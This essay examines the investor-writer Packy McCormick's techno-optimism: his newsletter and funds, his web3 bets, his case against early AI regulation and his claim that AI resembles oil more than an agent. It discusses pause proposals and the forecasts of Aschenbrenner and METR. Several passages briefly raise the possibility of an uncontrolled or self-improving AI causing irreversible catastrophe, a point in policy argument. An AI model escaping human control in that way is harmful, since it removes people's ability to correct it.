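# Packy McCormick's techno-optimist case for accelerating AI

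## Packy McCormick, Not Boring and optimism as a strategy

Packy McCormick is an American writer and venture capitalist. He writes Not Boring, a newsletter about technology companies and the ideas behind them, and runs Not Boring Capital, a small investment firm that backs many of the companies he writes about. Since 2023 he has argued that AI is a powerful tool, not a rival to humanity, and that regulating it early is the larger danger. Much of his later argument relies on a theory of optimism he had already developed while picking start-ups.

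Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence in every area. Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress has mostly improved human life and should be encouraged. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, though McCormick uses the name as shorthand for people worried about AI risk. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement, begun in 2022, whose members want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little regulation.

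### The newsletter and the fund

McCormick studied economics and philosophy at Duke University and spent the summer of 2008 on an energy trading desk, according to Alto, an investment company that interviewed him for its podcast. He then became an investment banking associate at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, according to *Packy McCormick*, a podcast page from Macro Ops. He left finance for New York start-ups in 2013 and became vice-president of experience at Breather, which signed five-year leases on office space and rented the rooms out by the hour. Breather had far more rooms than customers, and in The OSVerse's *How Writing Shapes Companies*, an interview from February 2026, McCormick recalls drafting a rescue plan with a colleague over a Christmas break. Breather's margins went from minus 25 per cent to plus 25 per cent, and he concluded that a clear document can change how people in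 a company work. He had left by the time the pandemic put Breather out of business. He began Not Boring in 2020 and earned nothing from writing for nine months.

Not Boring had 80,476 subscribers in October 2021 and 256,606 in January 2026. For most of its history all of it was free to read, and it made money from sponsorship. Some companies buy a slot at the top of an issue. Others pay for a "Sponsored Deep Dive", an essay McCormick writes about them that can run to 15,000 words. Paragraph, a publishing platform, reports that he writes one for about every twenty companies that ask. He recently added a paid section, where he helps founders and researchers write up their own ideas.

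McCormick also invests through venture funds. The first, launched in July 2021, closed at $9.9 million. His *Fund II Memo*, from late 2021, lists the amount to be raised for the second as $30 million on its opening page but $25 million in its summary of terms. He announced a third in a January 2023 letter in Not Boring, with a target of $30 million and a ceiling of $50 million. By then the first two funds had invested in 207 companies. The letter puts losses at $270,000, or 0.69 per cent of the capital invested, which implies that about $39 million had been invested. These are small sums in venture capital, and the firm usually takes a minor share of a round that someone else leads.

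Each part of the business helps the others. An essay on a field attracts founders who work in it. Hoping for another essay, they let a small investor into a crowded round, and that essay, once written, helps the company find customers and staff. McCormick says that without the newsletter he would be "a very average venture investor at best".

### Three claims about optimism

McCormick says Not Boring's mission is "to make the world more optimistic". He pursues it partly through the Weekly Dose of Optimism, a Friday email with five promising stories about new medicines, AI models and other advances. He suggested the email in *Optimism*, a June 2022 Not Boring essay that is still his fullest account of what he means by the word.

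The essay dismisses "blind optimism", the assumption that bad outcomes will not happen, as no more useful than pessimism. It takes its own definition of optimism from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. On this view, if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it stands in the way, and people fail because they did not have the right knowledge in time. This leaves no room for despair, but it does leave room for criticism, since Deutsch thinks that progress comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses.

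McCormick draws three larger conclusions from this fairly modest doctrine: that things will probably go well, that believing so helps to make it true, and, speaking as an investor, that optimists earn more. Evidence for one of these conclusions does little to support the others.

For the forecast he relies mainly on the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* charts long rises in income, health and safety. He contrasts those charts with a 2021 Pew poll in which 68 per cent of Americans expected their children to be no better off than themselves. The record is good evidence against general pessimism but weaker evidence about any particular new technology, because an average over past inventions is a poor guide to one that differs from them in kind. Deutsch does not offer a forecast either. He calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and his principle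 implies that a solution exists but not that anyone will find it soon enough.

McCormick's argument that optimism "shapes reality" starts with a claim by Alex Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, that ambitious time estimates make engineering projects finish sooner, while cautious ones let the work expand to fill the time. McCormick also thinks President Kennedy's 1962 speech promising a Moon landing made it happen sooner, though he concedes that such counterfactuals are impossible to prove.

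He gives a better example in Not Boring's *a16z*, his January 2026 essay on the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). When the Berkeley researchers behind the software company Databricks sought $200,000, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz offered them $10 million. He later put their chief executive in touch with the head of Microsoft, after other investors' introductions had led nowhere. Databricks is now worth $134 billion, and its chief executive doubts that it would have survived without a16z. McCormick writes that belief is more valuable "when you have the power to make it self-fulfilling".

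Optimism works here through money, introductions and a bigger plan. It helps when the result depends on how hard people try and who joins them. But morale doesn't affect whether a reactor design is sound, or whether a trained AI system will behave well in conditions nobody has tested, and confidence may do harm in such cases if it leads people to check less.

### Why investors can afford to be wrong

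The third claim has the strongest support. Alto's notes report McCormick's view that optimism is the best strategy for long-run returns. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Optimism is an Investment Strategy* (2026) makes the same argument, but adds that an investor also needs a plan for when things go wrong.

Suppose an investor puts $1 into each of ten companies. Nine fail and return nothing, but the tenth returns $30, so the investor triples the original $10 despite being wrong nine times out of ten. Closer scrutiny might have saved $4 by avoiding four of the failures, but it would have forfeited $30 if it had also ruled out the tenth company. This is the reasoning behind the rule "Maximize winners > minimize losers" in Not Boring's *Playing Solo Games*, McCormick's October 2021 letter to his investors.

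In McCormick's own, more extreme example, a $100,000 stake in the 2018 seed sale of Solana, a cryptocurrency network, would have been worth $424.4 million when he wrote. A $10 million fund holding that stake would have returned 42 times its money even if all its other investments had become worthless. He admits it would take "some mental gymnastics" to convince himself that he would have bought it.

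That admission matters, because only investors who hold the winner make money. If each company has a one-in-ten chance of being the $30 success, the average result is still three times the money, but a fund of ten companies has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of owning no success. With fifty companies the chance drops to roughly half of one per cent, if their results are independent. This supports buying widely, as McCormick did when he backed 79 companies in two quarters, more clearly than it supports optimism. Horowitz made his fortune on Databricks partly because he was pessimistic about Hadoop, the data software then in fashion, and declined to back it while his partner Marc Andreessen complained that they had missed the boom.

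The calculation also assumes that no loss can exceed the stake. If one company's failure also wiped out the other nine holdings and barred the investor from ever investing again, the investor would lose the winner's $30 too. Making many bets protects a venture fund, but repeating this kind of gamble makes ruin more likely. A society that takes a hundred risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe, has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. The average payoff can stay high throughout if the prizes are large enough, because a few enormous successes outweigh the many cases that end in ruin. But a civilisation gets only one of these outcomes and cannot diversify across them.

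McCormick quotes a sentence from Deutsch that allows for this case. Deutsch claims that any innovation "that does not destroy the growth of knowledge" can do limited harm and unlimited good. McCormick drops that condition in the heading for his own argument, where he describes the downside of optimism as limited and the upside as uncapped.

His main example, nuclear power, does satisfy it. He counts 47 deaths from radiation in nuclear power accidents, 46 at Chernobyl and one at Fukushima, and separately mentions the hundreds who died in the Fukushima evacuation. By his figures, coal is 351 times as dangerous per unit of energy. Reactor accidents are terrible but limited in scale, and decades of operation have given people figures to reason with. He also argues that refusing a technology can kill people, a point that anyone urging caution has to answer. He reports that after Germany shut down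 its reactors, pollution from the coal plants that replaced them caused an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year.

Any decision about AI should therefore consider both the harm from delay and the chance of a loss that nothing could offset. That chance depends on what AI systems are and what they can do, and it can't be estimated from the returns on a portfolio of start-ups.

### The web3 bet

McCormick has already applied his strategy once to a contested technology, web3. Its supporters use the name for internet services built on cryptocurrency networks, in which users hold tradable tokens that may also serve as shares or votes. He put about 11 per cent of his first fund into web3 and told investors in the second to expect more. By January 2023, 67 of his 207 portfolio companies, nearly a third, were in web3.

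The fund's early results were very strong. Braintrust, a marketplace for freelance workers, launched a token, and the fund's stake rose fourteenfold within a couple of months. McCormick predicted that Braintrust's model would "wipe the floor with" its established rival Upwork. The fund could not sell for a year, and he said he would have held on anyway. Crypto prices collapsed in 2022. In his January 2023 letter, he wrote that the funds had kept every token they were free to sell except one, which was not Braintrust's, so the fund had never turned the fourteenfold gain into cash.

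He kept defending web3 during the slump. In *Optimism*, written at the time, he agreed with an estimate that 95 per cent or more of it would fail, but called it an experiment whose lessons would outlast the failures. He also acknowledged the scams, but thought they did more damage by strengthening the cynics' case than they did directly. The following month he argued the case for crypto on The Ringer's *Crypto Crash Part II* (2022), where the host asked what tens of thousands of people and dozens of billions of dollars had built that improved on what already existed. On another podcast, the entrepreneur Zach Weinberg asked him for one real use. McCormick suggested mortgages on a blockchain, an example he said he chose more or less at random, and a clip of Weinberg picking the answer apart spread across Twitter.

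Only one of the 67 web3 companies had closed by January 2023, and it returned about 70 per cent of its capital. This low failure rate is less impressive than it sounds, because start-ups that raised cash in a boom can survive for years without finding customers. The strategy also depended on a few huge successes, which had not yet come, rather than on avoiding failures. After fees, the first fund stood at 1.21 times the money invested and the second at 1.04. These figures are unaudited and cover all the companies, not just those in web3. McCormick reasonably described the numbers as "nothing to write home about" and too early to mean much.

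The lessons he listed in that letter are more informative than the returns. In 2021 he had planned to spend "less time poking holes in companies" and to trust the research of bigger funds. In 2023 he told himself not to rely on other investors' conviction, to invest more slowly and to own fewer companies. He was still "unapologetically bullish" on web3 in the long term.

By February 2026 he was harder on himself, telling The OSVerse that he had been overconfident for a novice and that his optimism had led him to underestimate how readily people will do bad things when they see the opportunity. He said stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) were doing well and open networks still fascinated him. His admitted mistake was more about the people who would use the technology than the technology itself, which is awkward for someone who also argues that AI is a tool, since a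 tool's dangers depend largely on who uses it. Shortly before, he had qualified his optimism in another way, writing in Not Boring (2025) that we need "means and meaning" and that a future of supersonic travel and unhappy scrolling would not be amazing.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the conflict of interest

McCormick's closest ties in the industry are to a16z, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He advised the firm's crypto arm for more than two years, though it no longer pays him. Andreessen and Chris Dixon, another a16z partner, have invested in Not Boring Capital. The two firms sometimes own shares in the same companies, and McCormick has many friends at a16z.

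He discloses all this near the top of his essay about a16z and describes himself as "about as far from an unbiased observer" as an outsider could be. The essay appeared on 9 January 2026, the day the firm announced $15 billion in new funds. McCormick had interviewed its partners and seen data on its returns. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz's shiny new $15 billion* (2026), published the same day, reports that a16z declined to make either founder available. The firm then ran McCormick's essay in its own newsletter as *The Power Brokers*. A month later, when his interviewer described a16z as the "Rebel Alliance" against an empire of established elites, McCormick counted himself among the rebels.

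McCormick says that a16z holds shares in OpenAI, xAI and SSI, and that its AI investments include companies that make up 44 per cent of the value of all private AI firms worth over $1 billion. His own holdings are far smaller but include Scale AI and the coding company Replit (O'Shea, 2025, *Packy McCormick, Not Boring*). Rules that slowed AI development could therefore cost him, his investors and his friends money.

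None of this makes his arguments false or shows that he is insincere. His opinions may well have come before the money, since he says that his essays drew the founders and investors to him. In his policy on paid essays, *Sponsored Deep Dive Thought Process*, he admits to "pretty obvious conflicts of interest". He writes only about companies that he would invest in and would cover unpaid, and he accepts fewer than a third of requests. This is a sensible test for preventing insincere praise, but it can do little about selection, because a writer who picks companies he already admires, and prefers asking what happens if things go right, will seldom publish the case against them. Even his evidence that optimism speeds up work came from the head of Scale AI, a company that his fund had backed and that had commissioned one of his paid essays.

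McCormick has lately gone further, arguing that the most biased narrator, "the one betting his or her livelihood" on an idea, is the most reliable. This is partly right, since founders know things that outsiders don't and suffer for their mistakes. Fund managers lose less when they are wrong. On the terms of his second fund, a $25 million pool would yield $2 million in management fees over four years, however it performed. If it tripled in value, his 20 per cent share of the profit would come to about $10 million before costs. If it went to zero, he would lose a commitment of $500,000, some of it paid out of the fees. The outside investors would bear most of the fund's losses, but they chose that risk, unlike anyone harmed by a badly controlled AI system. The money McCormick could lose on a bad investment is no assurance that he has judged the risk to those people correctly.

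## Regulation, AI pauses and the contest between extreme positions

McCormick most fully explains how he thinks governments should treat AI in *Narrative Tug-of-War*, an essay published in Not Boring on 28 November 2023. Eleven days earlier, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it reinstated him within a week. The affair brought into the newspapers a quarrel among technologists that McCormick describes as effective altruism against effective accelerationism. He argues that outsiders misread the quarrel when they take either side at its word.

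### The rope and the knot

McCormick pictures the debate as a tug-of-war. One team argues that AI will kill everyone, the other that it will save the world, and the knot in the middle of the rope is policy. He equates the knot with the Overton window, the range of policies and ideas that are politically acceptable at a given time. Each team asks for more than it would settle for in order to move the knot its way, without expecting to win everyone over. He compares this to a company that advertises a $7,000 subscription so that customers will find the $69 one reasonable.

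McCormick thinks people argue for extreme positions so that a more careful view can form in the middle, and he reads two famous texts of 2023 this way. In Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, wrote that governments should shut down all large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models), cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* made the case for almost unchecked technological progress and listed "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of an enemy campaign. McCormick calls both positions absurd "in a vacuum", but he thinks the critics who said so missed the purpose of arguing for them.

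This reading fits Andreessen fairly well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, his firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argues for regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development, which is a larger role for law than the manifesto suggests. Still, Meyer (2023) treated the manifesto as real politics in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen was also about to appear at an AI forum run by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Someone with that access may get what he asks for, whether or not he meant it as an opening bid.

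The reading fits Yudkowsky badly. He wrote his article because he thought a more moderate proposal, a six-month pause, fell far short of what was needed. A negotiator who was exaggerating his demands would have welcomed that proposal as a gain. The passage McCormick quotes also makes clear that the air strike was a last resort for enforcing an international agreement, but his summary omits the agreement. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also describes how Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares kept warning about extinction when public talk of it faded after 2023.

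An account of how policy forms can be accurate without showing that the resulting policy is good. If 0 means no rules on AI and 10 means a total shutdown, camps at 2 and 8 have a midpoint of 5. If the cautious camp moves its demand to 10, the midpoint rises to 6, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. McCormick's pricing example has the same flaw, since the $7,000 plan exists to make people pay more than they otherwise would.

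A reader made a similar complaint in the comments at Not Boring. The reader wrote that the real question is under what conditions AI would cause human extinction, and that the answer depends on technical facts that no compromise between factions can change. Another reader replied that societies have always organised themselves through stories and politics and have never handed power to dispassionate experts. The two points are compatible. Even if McCormick is right about how laws get made, legislators would still need to know whether the danger is real.

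The first reader also objected to McCormick's description of the cautious team. McCormick presents the AI dispute as the latest round of an old fight between people who want growth and people who don't. But many of those who first worried about AI were transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, and they wanted superintelligence because they expected it to bring enormous prosperity. Some later became pessimistic about making it safe. Defending growth does not address their concern, because they already want growth and believe that an uncontrolled AI would end it.

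### The case against early rules

McCormick does not simply recommend the midpoint. He sides with the techno-optimists, and his reasons come down to five steps:

1. Prophets of doom, from Thomas Malthus to Paul Ehrlich, keep turning out to be wrong.
2. Fear sells, so public debate leans against technology.
3. Rules are hard to undo once governments have made them, and they tend to tighten, as happened with nuclear power.
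4. The cautious side therefore has to win only once, while the optimists must keep the contest going until people have seen the benefits.
5. Bad regulation is a bigger risk than no regulation.

Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply, and Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve. Both underestimated invention. They are poor precedents for the AI debate because the feared danger there is itself an invention. One of McCormick's admirers commented that Malthus had reasoned well from the figures he had and could not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. This history should worry optimists too, because a new technology broke a pattern that had held for centuries.

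A record of failed warnings is also hard to interpret. Some warnings look false in hindsight because people acted on them, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And the record can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Past failures justify asking AI pessimists for a detailed argument, but they can't show that the argument is wrong.

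The claim that fear sells is plausible, though both sides use fear. Fortune's *America could 'lose the AI race'* (2026) reports a January 2026 warning from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, that too much pessimism could lead to that loss. Public fear also produced little caution among officials in the two years after McCormick's essay. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force writes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of its thirty members focused on safety, while the rest had come to talk about growth.

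Opinion in Washington shifted only later. In *The times they are a-changin’*, Kahn (May 2026) reported that the White House was warming to regulation as a public backlash against AI grew. McCormick had good reason to expect the backlash, but he expected it to produce restrictive law before AI's benefits could become clear. Instead, American federal policy mostly moved away from restriction for more than two years.

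### What nuclear power shows about the ratchet

The argument depends most on its third step, because if governments can easily repeal bad rules, they can try some and correct their mistakes. McCormick's example of rules that only tighten is nuclear energy. American regulators adopted the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which sets no fixed limit. Jack Devanney, a critic of the principle, argues that "reasonable" came to mean whatever a plant could afford. When fossil fuels became expensive in the 1970s, nuclear plants could spend more on safety and still compete, so regulators required more. Coal became cheaper after 1980, but the requirements stayed, and nuclear power could no longer compete.

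McCormick gave a more complicated account on his own podcast around the time he wrote the essay. In Age of Miracles' *The Untold History of Nuclear Energy*, he and his co-host Julia DeWahl name increasing regulation as only one of five causes of the industry's decline. The others are the conduct of the Atomic Energy Commission, a downward economic spiral, the environmental movement, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their guest Rod Adams, a historian of the industry, says that orders for large reactors dwindled after 1973 and had reached zero by 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had grown by 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil embargo, when it shrank and left utilities with more plants on order than they needed. McCormick compares this to the overbuilding of internet cables a generation later.

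The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* likewise attributes nuclear power's decline mainly to "unfavorable economics and poor regulation" and treats public fear as a smaller cause. Regulation did real damage by both accounts, but the history doesn't support the idea that frightened people could kill the industry by winning a single vote.

The podcast also contains a warning for technology's promoters, because in its account part of the public's distrust of nuclear power came from optimists who had promised too much. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. According to another guest, the nuclear advocate Emmet Penney, its officials put the chance of an accident at one in a billion when they already had accidents on record, some of which they had tried to cover up. DeWahl says this set a standard no plant could meet, so ordinary mishaps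 later looked like disasters.

Even nuclear rules are now loosening. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, describe new policies that reduce oversight to speed up construction, and say that AI companies' demand for power has put pressure on regulators to reconsider the exposure principle. They consider this dangerous. It also shows that strict rules can be reversed, although a reversal that takes about fifty years comes too late for people who needed the electricity in the meantime. McCormick was right that such rules are hard to undo, but he went too far in calling their passage "game over".

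### AI rules since 2023

AI rules have proved much easier to reverse. Four weeks before McCormick's essay, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The EU's AI Act is a full statute, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed adjusting it as part of a wider package to simplify regulation. CSIS's *Trump’s Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays* discusses the delays this would bring.

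The revoked order is the weaker of these two examples. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Sehgal, 2026) explains to Vermont's legislators that an executive order is not a law passed by Congress, and that a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders without Congress, as most do. The proposal to delay the European act is stronger evidence against McCormick, because it concerns legislation that took years to negotiate and that companies had already begun preparing for. But postponing a duty does not abolish it, and the duty may become harder to remove once officials and firms have organised their work around it.

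Opponents of regulation have also tried to lock in their position. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* covered a 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban on AI regulation, which unsettled even some on the right. The proposal failed. Trump then signed an order that, according to The Deep View, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted federal grants to states with "onerous" ones. The ban would have worked like McCormick's ratchet in the opposite direction, by stopping legislators from responding to anything they learned about AI during those ten years.

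In 2026 policy swung back. In May Trump decided at the last minute not to release an order inviting AI companies to submit new models for government review 90 days before release. TBPN's *Sacks Spikes AI EO* relays a Politico report that Sacks had urged him to drop it. But on 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", yet builds much of what a mandatory system would need. McCormick could fairly point to that as the start of a ratchet. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the administration as wavering between two incompatible stories about AI, which sounds more like McCormick's knot sliding back and forth than a ratchet.

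California's SB 1047 offers a further test of the idea that the cautious side needs to win only once. The bill would have set safety duties for the developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. McCormick had warned that regulation might concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies, and opponents of the bill said the big developers were behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, while xAI and eventually Anthropic supported it. This is good evidence against the opponents' accusation, though another law could still favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply.

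### Which mistakes are final

Another reader of McCormick's essay agreed that the contest is unfair but thought he had the unfairness backwards. In this reader's view, a single mistake by accelerationists, one uncontrolled AI, would make everyone lose permanently, while the cautious side has to hold back dangerous systems until people learn how to make them safe, which might take decades. The reader assumes that such an AI is possible and that nobody could contain it. If both are true, this asymmetry is stronger than McCormick's, because a society can repeal a bad law after fifty years but cannot recover from extinction.

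The same difficulty affects his claim that "bad regulation is a bigger risk than no regulation". If a bad rule delayed by five years a group of medicines that would save 100,000 lives a year, 500,000 people would die who could have been saved. If a good rule lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive on average, even if future generations count for nothing. The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is, whether a rule would make it less likely, and how often governments write good rules, none of which McCormick estimates.

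One of McCormick's defenders responded in the comments by asking how many people had died from ChatGPT, and said anyone could demand restrictions on anything by claiming that it will be too late once the harm appears. A tiny probability of an enormous loss can justify almost any policy, so people who want to use state power should provide evidence.

Such evidence can come before anyone dies, however. The Internet Governance Project attributes the June 2026 order to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find weaknesses in software. The administration had sneered at AI safety a year earlier, but it changed course because of a capability people could test. This is a better basis for rules than the track record of Malthus or a guess about the end of the world. But it also weakens the case for delay, since regulators can act on a measured capability before anyone uses it to do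 harm.

### McCormick, e/acc and d/acc

McCormick shares many beliefs with e/acc and the manifesto. He thinks that growth is better than stagnation, that problems have solutions, and that technology and capitalism have raised living standards. Like e/acc, he is wary of letting one government or a few companies control AI.

McCormick disagrees with Andreessen about risk. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a demoralisation campaign, whereas McCormick says that technology is no panacea and that there are "real concerns" to address. Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media used in its headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. McCormick also thinks that refusing a technology can kill, but he doesn't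 accuse his opponents of murder. He even thinks they serve a purpose, since without them there would be no tension to produce a compromise. In one respect he differs even more from e/acc's founders. In their early notes on the movement, they professed no particular allegiance to biological life, while his optimism is about what people will do with better tools.

McCormick is not entirely even-handed. He describes one team as trying to scare the public into hasty regulation and the other as buying time for the truth to emerge. A reader accused him of pulling for e/acc while claiming only to describe the middle, and his tug-of-war metaphor supports the charge. He draws a "regulation line" on the ground and says the cautious side wins outright if the knot crosses it, so any regulation counts as a defeat for the other side. His phrase "bad regulation" implies that there could be good regulation,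 but he gives no example of any.

McCormick welcomes d/acc, a compromise that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed the day before. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people and support defence and decentralisation, and to be selective about the rest. McCormick calls this a "third, middle way", though he leaves open whether it is the answer. He credits the extremes with making room for it, but Buterin might well have written his essay without them. McCormick also takes it as a good sign that Andreessen and Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, both shared the essay, although doing so took little effort.

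Unlike McCormick, Buterin argues in his essay that AI differs from earlier technologies and deserves unusual care, so the failed predictions of Malthus and Ehrlich would not reassure him. In January 2025 he went further and suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Someone who regards regulation as the losing side would find this middle position hard to accept.

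### Silence on the pause proposals

The best-known proposal to slow AI is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, and over 30,000 eventually did.

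McCormick appears never to have addressed the letter in print. His essay on AI and jobs, Not Boring's *Intelligence Superabundance*, came out on 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter made news, and does not mention it. Other optimists did respond. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, for example, rejected the proposal in *No to the AI Pause*. In *Narrative Tug-of-War*, McCormick quotes Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown but omits the milder letter that prompted it, which makes the cautious side look more extreme than much of it was. One reader complained about the omission and described the letter as a call to "tap the brakes". That description fits the six-month pause the letter asked for but slightly understates its threat of a moratorium.

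The slowdown proposals of 2026 would have given McCormick more to argue with. In June Anthropic, a leading AI developer worried about AI that improves itself, said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* explains that the signatories of another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, mostly want rapid progress but not a sudden leap to superintelligence. He quotes a comparison of pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and of pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

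McCormick seems to have made no public comment on any of these. He discussed policy with the law scholar Kevin Frazier in a Lawfare podcast interview, *In Defense of Optimism with Packy McCormick*, on 3 March 2026, before Anthropic and the AI Futures Project made their proposals. The episode's published description mentions the power of narratives and the intersection of investing and policy, but not his views on pauses or AI law.

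McCormick (2026) came closest to commenting in February 2026, a month before the interview. *Weekly Dose of Optimism #179* reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had used their own AI agents to help build their newest models. He recognised that people who expect a very fast AI take-off believe it will happen through this mechanism, and told his readers to "have fun playing with your new geniuses this weekend". Four months later, Anthropic gave the same mechanism as its reason for wanting the option to stop.

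McCormick's opposition to strict control is conditional. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, published in Not Boring in June 2024, he writes, "If AI is God, governments should lock it down," but if it is more like oil, they should promote it. He thinks it is like oil, so he opposes nationalising it. This argument makes policy depend on the technical question that a reader had accused him of skipping, and it commits him to accepting severe restrictions if his answer is wrong.

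## Whether AI is more like oil or a god

In *The Goldilocks Zone*, his Not Boring essay of 18 June 2024, McCormick explains why he compares AI to oil. A couple of weeks earlier, he had listened to four hours of an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after. McCormick agreed with the logic but felt the conclusion was wrong.

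### The forecast he was answering

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by any gain in the efficiency of the algorithms. He expects it to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the four years after GPT-4, with bigger computer clusters contributing a factor of 100 to 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 10 to 1,000. His best guess for the total is 100,000, which is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

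He compared GPT-2's abilities roughly to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's, so another jump of that size should produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He thought models might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, he also expected the American government to nationalise the research to keep its secrets safe and to stop private companies from becoming the most powerful actors in the world.

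McCormick likes this style of forecasting. He cites William Hertling, who plotted modem speeds in 1996 and predicted streaming video for 2005, the year YouTube appeared. Hertling measures the yearly increase, extends the line, and works out what becomes possible at each point. McCormick thinks Aschenbrenner measured and extended the line correctly but was wrong about what would be possible at the end of it, because GPT-4 was never much like a high-school student.

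### A brilliant student who wants nothing

To explain the difference, McCormick invents a student called Chad. Chad sleeps while his parents play him all of human knowledge through small speakers, and he remembers it. When they wake him he answers their questions, at first incoherently and later better than any PhD. The neighbours pay him to write marketing copy and develop drugs, and the town becomes the richest in history. But Chad never gets up unless somebody asks him to, and he does not care whether anyone wakes him again. Preschoolers know almost nothing, yet they invent games, want ice cream and try to stay up past their bedtime.

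McCormick argues from this that adding knowledge to a system does not create agency, by which he means having goals and drives of its own, just as solar panels will keep getting cheaper without ever starting to produce fusion reactions. A system without drives has no wish to displace anybody, so he sees AI as a fuel that multiplies what people can do and thinks governments should promote it.

McCormick calls the essay a gut feeling and an outsider's common-sense view. He says he is no AI researcher and admits that he has no technical reason to prefer the sceptic François Chollet to Aschenbrenner. He is also sure that human-like AGI will arrive "at some point on some path". This limits his argument more than he acknowledges, because the comparison with oil then applies only to the language models of his day. Any policy based on it would need reviewing whenever developers changed their methods.

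McCormick's view is also hard to test, because his standard for human-like intelligence is the "Smell Test", which asks whether the thing across from you really seems human. The day before McCormick published his essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used language models to score 71 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet had designed to defeat them. McCormick added a note saying that no particular test result would change his mind. In December 2025 he again relied on his impression, writing in Not Boring that the essay was "holding up really well" and that AI "feels no closer to agency".

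### Building the ability to act

McCormick's separation of knowledge from agency is a sensible correction to charts that rank minds on a single scale. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* likewise lists AI's "spiky" skills, superhuman in some respects and idiotic in others, among the reasons superintelligence might take longer to follow AGI. McCormick's reply to Aschenbrenner is partly mistaken, though, because it attributes the three to six powers of ten to computing power, algorithms and "unhobbling" combined. Aschenbrenner counted only the first two in that figure and treated unhobbling as a separate kind of progress.

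Unhobbling means removing the obstacles that stop a model from using knowledge it already has. Developers can let it reason step by step, give it tools such as a web browser, or train it to plan and correct its own errors. Aschenbrenner expected this work to turn chatbots into agents that could work on a project for weeks and deliver the result. He never claimed that knowledge alone would enable a model to act.

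He also had some evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had set GPT-4 tasks that required acting and not just answering. The base model managed 5 per cent of them. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, managed 20 per cent, and better training and tools later raised the figure to nearly 40 per cent. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the success rate rose about eightfold without another round of the large-scale training that McCormick compares to Chad's speakers.

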